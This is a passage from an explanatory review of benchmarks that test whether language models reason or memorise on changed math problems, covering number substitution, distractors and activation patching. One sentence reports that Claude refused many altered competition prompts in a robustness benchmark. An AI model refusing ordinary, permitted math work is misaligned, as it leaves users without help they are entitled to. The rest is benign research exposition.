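The benchmark seems better suited to measuring fluency with mathematical notation than to telling reasoning from memorisation, the use Negi and colleagues recommend. A model that recognises Janet's problem despite the new expressions can still recall the answer 18, and a model that has never seen the problem may fail only because it gets an expression wrong. The specialised models' advantage fits this reading, since they have presumably had more practice with such expressions.

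### Newer models

Singh and colleagues tested 12 newer models, two of them at two reasoning settings, on the GSM-Plus variants of GSM-Symbolic's 100 base problems, excluding variants with missing conditions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 2.4 on GSM-Symbolic and 1.2 on paraphrases of the same problems. Grok 3 lost 3.8 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.2 and Llama 4 Scout 6.9. More reasoning did not reliably help. Moving from the minimal to the medium setting reduced GPT-5's drop from 4.8 to 3.8 points but increased GPT-5.1's from 6.0 to 6.5.

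In 2024, GPT-4 lost 5.1 points on the same seven types, but that was measured over all 1,319 base problems. Models so much better at mathematics should also handle these changes better, so faulty variants may explain part of their drop. If about 38 of the 700 variants were faulty, a perfect solver would lose 5.4 points. Added and reversed operations may also account for much of the drop, but the results are not split by type.

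The team's own variants go further than rewording. Language models wrote new stories around the original numbers and calculations, such as turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, and people checked the results. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on average after a filter had removed many of the variants that three other models all solved. The drop was 2.3 points without the filter and 12.0 with its strictest setting. Much of that increase must come from selection, since a problem that one of three models gets wrong is likely to be flawed or hard for other models too.

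## Functional MATH and MATH-Perturb: changed competition problems

GSM8K problems need only arithmetic, and most can take new numbers without needing a new method. Competition problems are harder to vary, because a different number can change which method works. In February 2024, Srivastava and colleagues tried varying problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They found much larger losses than those later reported for GSM-Symbolic, but much of the difference comes from how they scored the models.

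### Problems as programs

The researchers rewrote each problem as a short program that picks inputs, writes the text and computes the answer. One base problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not adjacent when the letters of SIXTEEN are randomly arranged. In a word of n letters with two E's, they are adjacent with probability 2/n, so the answer is (n − 2)/n, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions. The method is the same, but the solver has to count the letters of a meaningless string, which may be harder for a model that processes text as tokens rather than letters.

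A snapshot contains one instance of every rewritten problem. The team published three snapshots, for October to December 2023, and kept the programs private so that nobody could train on future snapshots. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems, including every problem that any of their 13 models had solved in its original form.

Static accuracy is the share of original problems that a model solves. Functional accuracy is the share that it solves in the original form and in all k snapshots. The reasoning gap is the percentage decrease from one to the other:

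reasoning gap = 100 × (static accuracy − functional accuracy) / static accuracy

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems (25.98%) and got 541 right in all four versions (10.82%). This gave it a gap of 58.35%, the smallest of any model. The largest was 80.31%. Srivastava and colleagues warned that better prompting would probably shrink these gaps. Their prompt gave a few examples and did not ask for a chain of thought, so the models mostly had to answer competition problems without written working.

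### A gap without memorisation

Suppose a solver has an 80% chance of getting any version of any problem right, and its errors are independent. Its expected accuracy is 80% on both the static problems and each snapshot, so its accuracy drop is zero. But with three snapshots, its functional accuracy is 0.8⁴ = 41%, and its reasoning gap is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, even though it has memorised nothing and a gap of 100% is supposed to mean full memorisation.

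For a success rate p, the gap is 1 − pᵏ, which grows as p falls. Srivastava and colleagues found larger gaps on MATH's harder levels and took this as a sign that models rely more on memory there. A solver that makes more mistakes on harder problems would produce the same pattern even if it didn't rely more on memory.

The researchers had evidence against such random errors. The gap was already close to its final value with one snapshot and hardly grew after that, whereas it would keep growing for the 80% solver. But the results also fit well with a solver that has no memorised items, always solves 10.8% of the problems, and has a 17% chance of solving each version of the others. Its static accuracy would be 26%, the same as GPT-4's.

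| Snapshots | Gap if every version has an 80% chance | Gap if 10.8% are certain and the rest have a 17% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% |
| 2 | 36% | 57% |
| 3 | 49% | 58% |

The second solver loses so much at once because the rule starts from the originals it got right, and it got more than half of those right by luck. One MATH problem, for example, concerns Euler's polynomial n² − n + 41 and asks for the smallest positive n at which two consecutive values share a factor greater than 1. A model can guess the answer, 41, because the number is in the question. A model that had memorised the originals would also lose most of its points on the first snapshot, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether a model remembered its answers or guessed them.

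The scoring also ignores any problem that a model fails in its original form but solves in a snapshot. Of GPT-4's 541 successes, 239 were on problems the team could not vary, so every "snapshot" repeated the original. Without those problems, GPT-4 still solved 302 of 1,060, and its gap rises to 72%.

Some variants were also much harder than their originals, or faulty. In one original, a spinner is labeled 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another is labeled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the task is to find the probability that the product of the two numbers spun is a two-digit even number (7/20). The program printed in the paper can generate questions about ten-digit products of five-digit numbers. It also usually adds extra numbers to the first spinner, while the text still says that the spinner has four sections. GPT-4 answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three versions, which is quite reasonable for a spinner with four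 sections and seven labels, but the researchers concluded that its success on the original had been spurious.

### Strict and loose scores

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) scored the same responses both ways. They made templates from three American school contests, the 2023 AMC and the harder 2024 and 2025 AIME, with up to five variants per problem. Their strict score gives credit only if a model solves every variant, and their loose score is the average over variants. The table shows the mean losses they report under the strict score for six models with 7 billion parameters, most of them trained further by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards). The last column averages the loose results for the same models. Both are percentages of the original score.

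| Contest | Loss, strict score | Loss, loose score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 47.9 | 15.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 58.8 | 16.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9 | 14.3 |

When scores are averaged over the variants, at least two thirds of each loss under the strict rule disappears, and the losses no longer increase with difficulty. Light-R1-7B-DS, for example, scored 40.8% on the original AIME 2024 and 40.6% on average on its variants, but 23.8% under the strict rule. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score because they want to measure consistency, which is sensible, but the fair comparison would be with how often a model solves the original problem five times in a row.

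Contamination may still explain part of the loose losses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete many MATH problems from memory, fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on the AMC problems. The strongest models lost much less. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 93.4% to 87.0% on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

### Changes that defeat the method

Changing only the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can carry out a familiar method with different values, but not whether it would notice that the method no longer applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes two variants of each of 279 problems from MATH's hardest level. Both edits are small, but the original method works only on the simple variant. The hard variant might raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number so large that trying every case is impractical. Both variants have new answers, so repeating the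 original answer never earns credit. Twelve PhD students wrote the variants, and a second person checked each answer.

In one original problem, three of the ten people sitting around a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. Any of the ten people can present second, and their two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices meet the condition and the answer is 1/36.

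The models could write a chain of thought but could not run programs. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the 18 models, with the drop from the original problems in brackets.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 (−0.7) | 78.5 (15.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 (1.4) | 78.1 (14.3) |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 (0.0) | 72.4 (15.4) |
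| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 (5.0) | 39.4 (27.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 (6.1) | 38.7 (25.8) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 (7.2) | 27.2 (31.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 (1.8) | 34.4 (22.6) |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 (13.6) | 5.7 (15.4) |

Across all 18 models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points on the simple variants and 19.9 on the hard ones.

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy on simple changes comes from problems that developers were free to train on. MATH-Perturb takes 164 of its 279 original problems from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points on the first group and 0.1 on the second. The contrast is clearest for MetaMath-13B, whose accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set. Simple changes can therefore reveal familiarity with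 particular problems, and by early 2025 they had revealed little of it for the MATH test set.

GPT-4 Turbo lost only 3% of its original score on the simple variants, while GPT-4 lost 58% on the functional version of MATH. Huang and colleagues see the smaller losses as a sign that newer models are more robust. Robustness may explain part of the difference, but they also let models write out their working, and they compared average accuracy instead of requiring models to solve four versions of a problem.

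### Old methods on new problems

The hard variants require harder mathematics, so even a solver that has memorised nothing should score lower on them. The wrong answers are better evidence of memorisation than the lower scores. In the problem about the presenters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned correctly that all three people must sit consecutively, then ignored the order and answered 1/12, as if it were solving the original. Over 20 attempts it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

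Another original problem asks for all integers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard variant changes the equation to ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2 and asks for the smallest n. OpenAI's o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both work, but in a quarter of its attempts it gave both as its answer, as if the problem still asked for all solutions.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors on problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. That would account for 8 or 9 points of o1-mini's 15.8-point drop, but an estimate from so few cases could easily be wrong by half. They found only one case of a model copying a whole solution, giving essentially the same response to a variant as to its original.

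MATH-Perturb also tested models with the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants. On the hard ones, it corrected some answers and made others wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. For the large models, the number of newly wrong answers was 18–40% of the number of errors they had made without the example. The original solution probably misled them in many of these cases, but any change to a prompt alters some answers. A comparison with an unrelated worked example would show how many.

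Comparing results on simple and hard variants can separate a model's ability to carry out a method from its ability to judge whether the method fits, which number substitution tests together. o1-mini lost no accuracy on the simple variants, so new numbers alone did not cause its trouble on the hard ones. GSM-Plus also includes changes that require a new method, but its added and reversed operations usually make the change obvious.

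*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* found similar errors in Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small model from 2025. The study used 164 problems from the AMC contests, each with an added premise that contradicts the rest. None of the model's 274 responses pointed out the contradiction, and 44% of them gave the answer to the original problem. The study is part of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition that turns olympiad problems into templates and in which entrants predict which of a model's successes will survive changes to the problems.

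### University problems

The Putnam competition for North American undergraduates is harder than anything in MATH. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 of its problems and provides programs that vary 100 of them. The programs only rename variables in 63 problems, which leaves the answers unchanged, and also change constants in the other 37. One of those 37 is to count the points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 that can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral. Replacing 2011 with 4680 changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398, but the proof stays the same.

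OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, with 41.9% on the full set. The abstract reports that it lost 19.6 points on the variants, or 46.8% of its score, but the results section reports a 17% decline. The larger percentage seems to come from dividing the 19.6 points by the score on all 522 problems instead of the score on the 100 that have variants. Most models scored lower on the variants, but the exact size of o1-preview's drop is unclear.

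Gulati and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with deliberate contamination. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to simulate a leak of the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. Exposure to test problems can therefore improve accuracy on variants and still create a very large drop from originals to variants, here 47 points. Since 63 of the 100 variants have the same answer as the original, the model must often have failed to connect a renamed problem with an answer it had learned.

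*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* tests the two kinds of change separately on all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four variants of each problem only rename its variables, such as calling a radius "monument" and a height "daybreak". A fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 78.4% of the originals, 73–75% of the renamed problems and 63.5% of those with new settings. Across 18 models, a new setting lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average.

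Most of the 10-point drop seems to come from the rewrites being harder, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that the main weakness of current models is carrying a plan over to a new setting. They had another language model compare each original with its rewrite without being told which was which, and it judged 487 of the rewrites harder and 27 easier. On the 537 pairs it judged equally hard, the average drop was 3.4 points, while the four kinds of renaming lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.0 points on the same problems.

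Newer models also show these drops. On a sample of the same problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 56.6% to 32.9% when the setting changed, and from 58.8% to 47.1% when random strings of letters replaced the variable names. The second drop is more striking because the mathematics is identical, but it was the only statistically significant result among four renaming tests, and the test used just 85 problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) finds that changes to the text alone can also still disrupt many models. It applies 13 such changes to AIME problems. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while most of the leading models handled them well. Claude was an exception because it refused many of the altered prompts, which lowers its score but is not evidence about its mathematical ability.

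### Beyond competition problems

Models have become much better at math since the first of these experiments. In early 2024, GPT-4 solved 26% of MATH without writing out its working. By 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved open research problems, including some of the most famous.

No model can have learned the solution to an unsolved problem from its training text, so these results refute any general claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. They also meet the standard Mirzadeh and colleagues set, that reasoning should reach a "novel" goal. They don't show that the models of 2024 were reasoning when they solved GSM8K or MATH problems, and MetaMath-13B's loss of 25 points on familiar training problems is still good evidence of memorisation in that model.

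Solving open problems doesn't show that today's models are consistent. A model needs to succeed only once, perhaps after many failed attempts, and others can then check the proof. Tests with changed problems measure how often a model is right when it has one attempt and nobody checks the answer.

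## Distractors: irrelevant statements and ambiguous ones

Distractors caused some of the larger accuracy drops on GSM-Plus, although they change neither the calculation nor the answer. But these tests work only if the added statement is irrelevant, and researchers disagree about whether some of the best-known distractors are irrelevant.

### One sentence before the question

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K's training set and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each, just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The inserted sentence might be that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

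A program built the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC from templates and varied three things. Each sentence was either close to the problem's topic or far from it, such as a remark about shoe size. It concerned either a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, or a stranger. Its number was either similar in size to the problem's own numbers or very different. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and didn't affect the answers. The full set has 58,052 problems, of which they used 4,000.

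OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the base problems and 72.4% of the variants when it wrote a chain of thought. Its successor text-davinci-003 dropped from 80.0% accuracy to 68.4%. When code-davinci-002 wrote programs instead, its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.4%, so leaving the arithmetic to a computer did not help.

Part of this drop may come from how the researchers chose the base problems. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and code-davinci-002 solved 60% of a broader GSM8K sample with the same prompt. Some of its successes on the 100 base problems were probably lucky, and any added sentence might have undone them. Comparing types of distractor largely avoids this difficulty. The model solved 80.7% of the problems with off-topic sentences and 63.1% with on-topic ones. It solved fewer when the sentences were about relatives and neighbours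 (68.3%) than when they were about strangers (76.6%), and the size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

A distractor can cause an error even if its number never enters the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, so a year's supply costs $48. The distractor is that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. One response used the 10 and gave $960. Another left out the 10 but didn't account for each bar lasting two months, and gave $96.

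Shi and colleagues also found that the model solved every distractor variant of only 6% of the base problems. This score has the same weakness as functional accuracy on MATH. With about 40 variants of each problem, a solver that is right 98% of the time would solve all 40 for only 45% of the base problems.

Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. A worked example that contained a distractor had a similar effect. Taking the most common of 20 sampled answers raised accuracy more, to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

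### Remarks that look relevant

A person can easily dismiss the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC. For GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements that only seem relevant to the question to the GSM-Symbolic templates. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

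All 25 models did worse on these problems, and for most of them the drop was much larger than on any other version of GSM-Symbolic with the same number of steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
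| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The widely quoted 65-point drop on GSM-NoOp is Phi-3-mini's, measured from its score on the full GSM8K test set. Chance does not plausibly explain the drops on GSM-NoOp, because Ivanova and colleagues found a significant one for every model, even though they had found little evidence that individual models did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K.

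Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models by changing the eight worked examples in the prompt. In one experiment, all eight were instances of the same template as the test problem, without the distractor, so the prompt showed the correct method eight times. The stronger models still did about as badly as before, though some weaker ones improved a lot. In the other experiment, the examples were other GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the distractors. Llama3-8B did no better with these, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

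The researchers concluded that the models convert statements into operations without understanding them, and that worked examples can't easily fix this. But the first experiment fits poorly with their wider theory. If a model solved problems by finding a similar one and following its steps, eight solved versions of the same problem should have been ideal examples. Ivanova and colleagues also make this point, and suggest that the models may struggle to match patterns within a prompt.

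### Is the remark really irrelevant?

People seldom mention a number for no reason, especially in a school problem, so a solver who assumes that the five small kiwis matter may be making a sensible guess about what the writer wanted. If so, GSM-NoOp partly measures how models interpret odd questions. This objection is stronger for some of the examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed than for others.

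The argument that the statement is ambiguous is weak for the kiwi problem. The question is how many kiwis Oliver has, and small kiwis still count. The word "but" hints that the small ones are an exception, and a reader could imagine that Oliver threw them away, but that isn't in the problem.

In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". "Assuming" normally introduces something the solver needs, so the wording suggests that the 10% belongs in the calculation. Liam pays $291 if the listed prices are current, or about $323 ($291 ÷ 0.9) if they are last year's. o1-preview answered $261.90, which is hard to defend on any reading. It took 10% off the listed prices, which gives what the shopping would have cost a year earlier.

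The objection is strongest for the problem about loaves. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" 3 loaves and 2 muffins. Giving food away does not change what it cost, so the literal answer is $60. But the donation is a condition in the question, so a reader could reasonably think the writer meant the food that is left. Both o1-preview and o1-mini calculated the difference for the remaining food and answered $39.

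The experiment with GSM-NoOp problems as worked examples is some evidence against the objection. Eight solutions that leave out such remarks should show a solver that they are meant to be ignored, but neither Llama3-8B nor Phi-3 benefited. These were small models, though, and might not have picked up the convention even if ambiguity had caused their errors.

### Filtering out the ambiguous distractors

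Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so nobody outside the company can check how many of its distractors are ambiguous. Researchers repeating the experiment in 2026 had to make their own set. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, 10 from each template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each in the style of the published examples, which gave 945 usable problems. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

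They then had GPT-5.5 label each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and it labeled only 117 as irrelevant. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the researchers used a version from 2024, so progress since then can't explain why it did so much better than in the original experiment.

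The filter removed some faulty problems, such as one with the distractor that reviewers had changed three of a player's baskets from three points to two, which may well alter the total. But it also rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which has no bearing on its current price. By that standard, it would probably also have rejected Liam's problem, to which o1-preview gave an indefensible answer. A language model did the filtering, and it may have labelled as ambiguous the statements that language models tend to misuse. The remaining problems would then be easy because the filter had removed the hard ones. Many of them do look easy, such as one in which four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls.

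Claude Opus 4.6 also labelled the distractors, and it kept 36% of them where GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Agreement between the two was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's labels, so the result depends less on how one model labels ambiguity. The result is still imprecise, because a score near 95% on 117 problems has a standard error of 2 points, and a true drop of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

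The replication makes it hard to argue that extra statements of any kind throw strong models off. GPT-4 lost only 2.5 points on GSM-Plus distractors, which also counts against that claim. Whether the models were reasonable to act on the rejected statements is a separate question. The best way to find out would be to give the problems to people, which neither team did. If most people also answered $39 to the question about the loaves, that answer would be weak evidence of failed reasoning.

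### Extra text, extra numbers and tempting meanings

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) made another version of GSM-NoOp, with better controls. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distractors for each template, and the researchers picked one that was plausible but did not affect the answer. They also wrote two neutral clauses, one that used the same number in a purely descriptive way and one with no number. The table shows how many points each addition took off the accuracy of three models that wrote out their working.

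| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without a number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, with the distractor's number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Distractor | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Making the problem longer had almost no effect. Adding an unneeded number lowered scores by a few points even when nothing in the text suggested using it, and ambiguity can hardly explain that. The rest of the drop, at least 12 points for each model, depends on what the distractor means. It could come from ambiguity or from a failure to see that a tempting statement is irrelevant. The experiment can't separate the two because the researchers chose the distractors by their own judgement.

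### Distractors that are irrelevant by construction

Synthetic problems can remove most of the ambiguity. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs in which each node is a quantity and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. A program finds the path of calculations that leads to the answer and adds quantities off that path. These distractors may depend on quantities on the path, but nothing on the path depends on them. The program then writes each relationship as a sentence and mixes the distractors in with the relevant sentences.

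The result, GSM-DC, is precise but reads oddly. In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The solver must find how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. A distractor gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. All arithmetic is modulo 5 to keep the numbers small. Only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 4 × 4 = 16 becomes 1.

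The researchers varied the number of distractors from 1 to 15 and the number of steps from 2 to 5, with 100 problems for each combination. They gave credit only if every equation in the working was correct and used quantities the model had already defined. On five-step problems, the score of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with 1 distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Scores this low with a single distractor suggest that the strict marking, or the unusual format, was itself a large obstacle. The models' final answers were right more often, and distractors reduced their accuracy less.

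Yang, Huang and colleagues report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, *m*:

error rate ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, they give δ as 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. The 0.49 exponent doesn't fit the scores above. With an error rate of 57% at one distractor, it would put the error rate above 100% at four. The two end points, 57% and 81%, imply an exponent of about 0.13. Accuracy clearly falls as distractors are added, but these figures don't establish how much faster it falls in longer problems.

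Training can remove much of the effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps. After training without distractors, it solved 82% of new problems of that length without distractors and 36% of those with them. After training with many distractors, it solved 82% and 78%. Most of the first version's errors on problems with distractors came from using the wrong quantities, not from bad arithmetic. These results fit an explanation that Mirzadeh and colleagues offered for GSM-NoOp, that models learn to use every statement because every statement in their training problems is needed. However, even the model trained with distractors solved only 19% of problems that had distractors and were longer than any in its training.

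Some 2025 reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, were still distractible. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, unrelated chats or misleading text to several benchmarks, including the AIME 2025 contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to between 81% and 83% on the contest, a drop of one or two of its 30 problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0% to about 70% with unrelated text and to 41.4% with misleading text written to resemble the problem. Across the noisy benchmarks, accuracy was lower when models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may have given them more chances to make mistakes, or harder problems may have led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

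### What distractors change inside a model

Attention heads, which are components of each layer, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. Lee and colleagues found that models put more of this weight on distractors when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. One would expect this of a model that is using the distractor, for whatever reason.

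Experiments that change attention heads can provide more evidence about causes. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that any token in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, whether or not it is relevant, and that switching off certain heads weakens the effect. This general tendency may contribute to distraction by irrelevant statements in math problems, but the paper's prompts test factual knowledge, where extra text can even help. Llama-3.1-8B continued a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football", but with "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian came first.

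*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant text makes some attention heads attend less to the question, and that these heads then contribute less to the correct answer. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those produced without the irrelevant text, the correct answer's score rose more than when they did the same for comparable heads. The irrelevant text was still in the prompt, so the change in these heads must cause part of the harm.

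Qu and Gomes used activation patching to find where a distractor takes effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They took 346 pairs in which the model solved the version with a neutral clause but failed the version with a distractor. The two clauses had the same length, so they could match the model's internal states position by position. One layer at a time, they copied the states for the whole problem from the neutral version into the distractor version, then let the model write its solution.

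Copying the states at any layer up to the 22nd restored the correct answer's probability almost completely. The effect then shrank to a tenth of that size by layer 36. By then, information from the problem had evidently already passed to the later tokens, so correcting the problem's representation came too late. The same layers matter when two problems require different operations, whereas a change in the numbers matters slightly later, around layer 40. The distractor therefore seems to alter the model's choice of operations, which is an error of formulation. But a model that reasonably took an ambiguous remark to be relevant would also choose different operations, so we can't tell from the layers alone whether the model misunderstood the problem.

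Qu and Gomes looked for the attention heads involved at the point where the model's working first turned to the distractor. Between layers 23 and 36, they identified 163 heads whose attention to the distractor pushed the model towards using it and 134 that pushed against. Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51% of the model's failures. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads in other layers corrected 19%, which suggests that many failures were marginal enough for almost any disturbance to reverse.

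The model also relies on these heads for ordinary problems, so they are not specific to resisting distractors. Switching off the 134 opposing heads made the model fail 53% of the ordinary problems it had previously solved, and switching off the other 163 made it fail 94%. Doubling those 163 also corrected a third of the distractor failures, although it should have made them worse if these heads mainly pushed the model towards the distractor. The random heads all came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the comparison is stronger evidence that this band of layers matters than that these particular heads do.

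## Building matched problem pairs for activation patching

Qu and Gomes could copy internal states between two versions of a problem only because the versions matched position by position. Templates make such pairs easy to produce, because a researcher can fill in the same template twice, changing only one thing.

Patching cannot detect anything the two problems have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one naming Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden. Patching between them can find the components that handle the person's identity, but not the ones that establish that the answer should be a country. Similarly, patching between two addition problems with different numbers can find where a model handles the numbers, but not how it identifies the operation as addition.

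### One pair, token by token

Cheng and colleagues build pairs in which a single verb determines the operation, with "buys" indicating addition and "eats" indicating subtraction. The table shows one such pair. It omits spaces, which different tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens) treat differently.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
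| Clean | Tom | has | 5 | apples | and | buys | 3 | . | Tom | now | has | 8 |
| Corrupted | Tom | has | 5 | apples | and | eats | 3 | . | Tom | now | has | 2 |

The model's state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two runs are identical at positions 1 to 5, and copying states there changes nothing. At position 6, the verb, the states differ from the embedding onward. From position 7 on, the tokens are the same, so the states can differ only because attention has brought in information that depends on the verb. The model predicts the answer from position 11. If copying the state there has no effect after layer 5 but flips the answer after layer 15, that information arrived between those layers.

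### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs. The clean run on the first problem supplies the saved states, the corrupted run shows what the model does with the second problem, and the patched run repeats the second problem with one state overwritten. ("Corrupted" only means changed, and the problem about eating apples is perfectly sound.)

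To measure the effect, the researcher compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, here "8" minus "2". The patching score puts the patched run on a scale between the other two:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

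Suppose the three runs give these logits:

| Run | Logit of "8" | Logit of "2" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Patched | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score is negative if the copied state pushes the model further towards "2".

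Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities. A component that raises the logits of all numbers equally does not help the model choose between 8 and 2, and its effect rightly cancels out of the difference. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. In a task about names, the clean answer had an average probability of 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 points. When effects were measured by probability, one attention head that earlier work had found to suppress the right answer did not stand out from the rest.

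The layer where the score begins to rise is more informative about where a computation happens than a high score alone, because a late state already contains the results of the clean run's earlier computation. For example, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer always gives a score of 1.

### Restoring and disrupting

Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the clean answer. A researcher can also copy a corrupted state into the clean run, which tests whether the original state is needed to keep the clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

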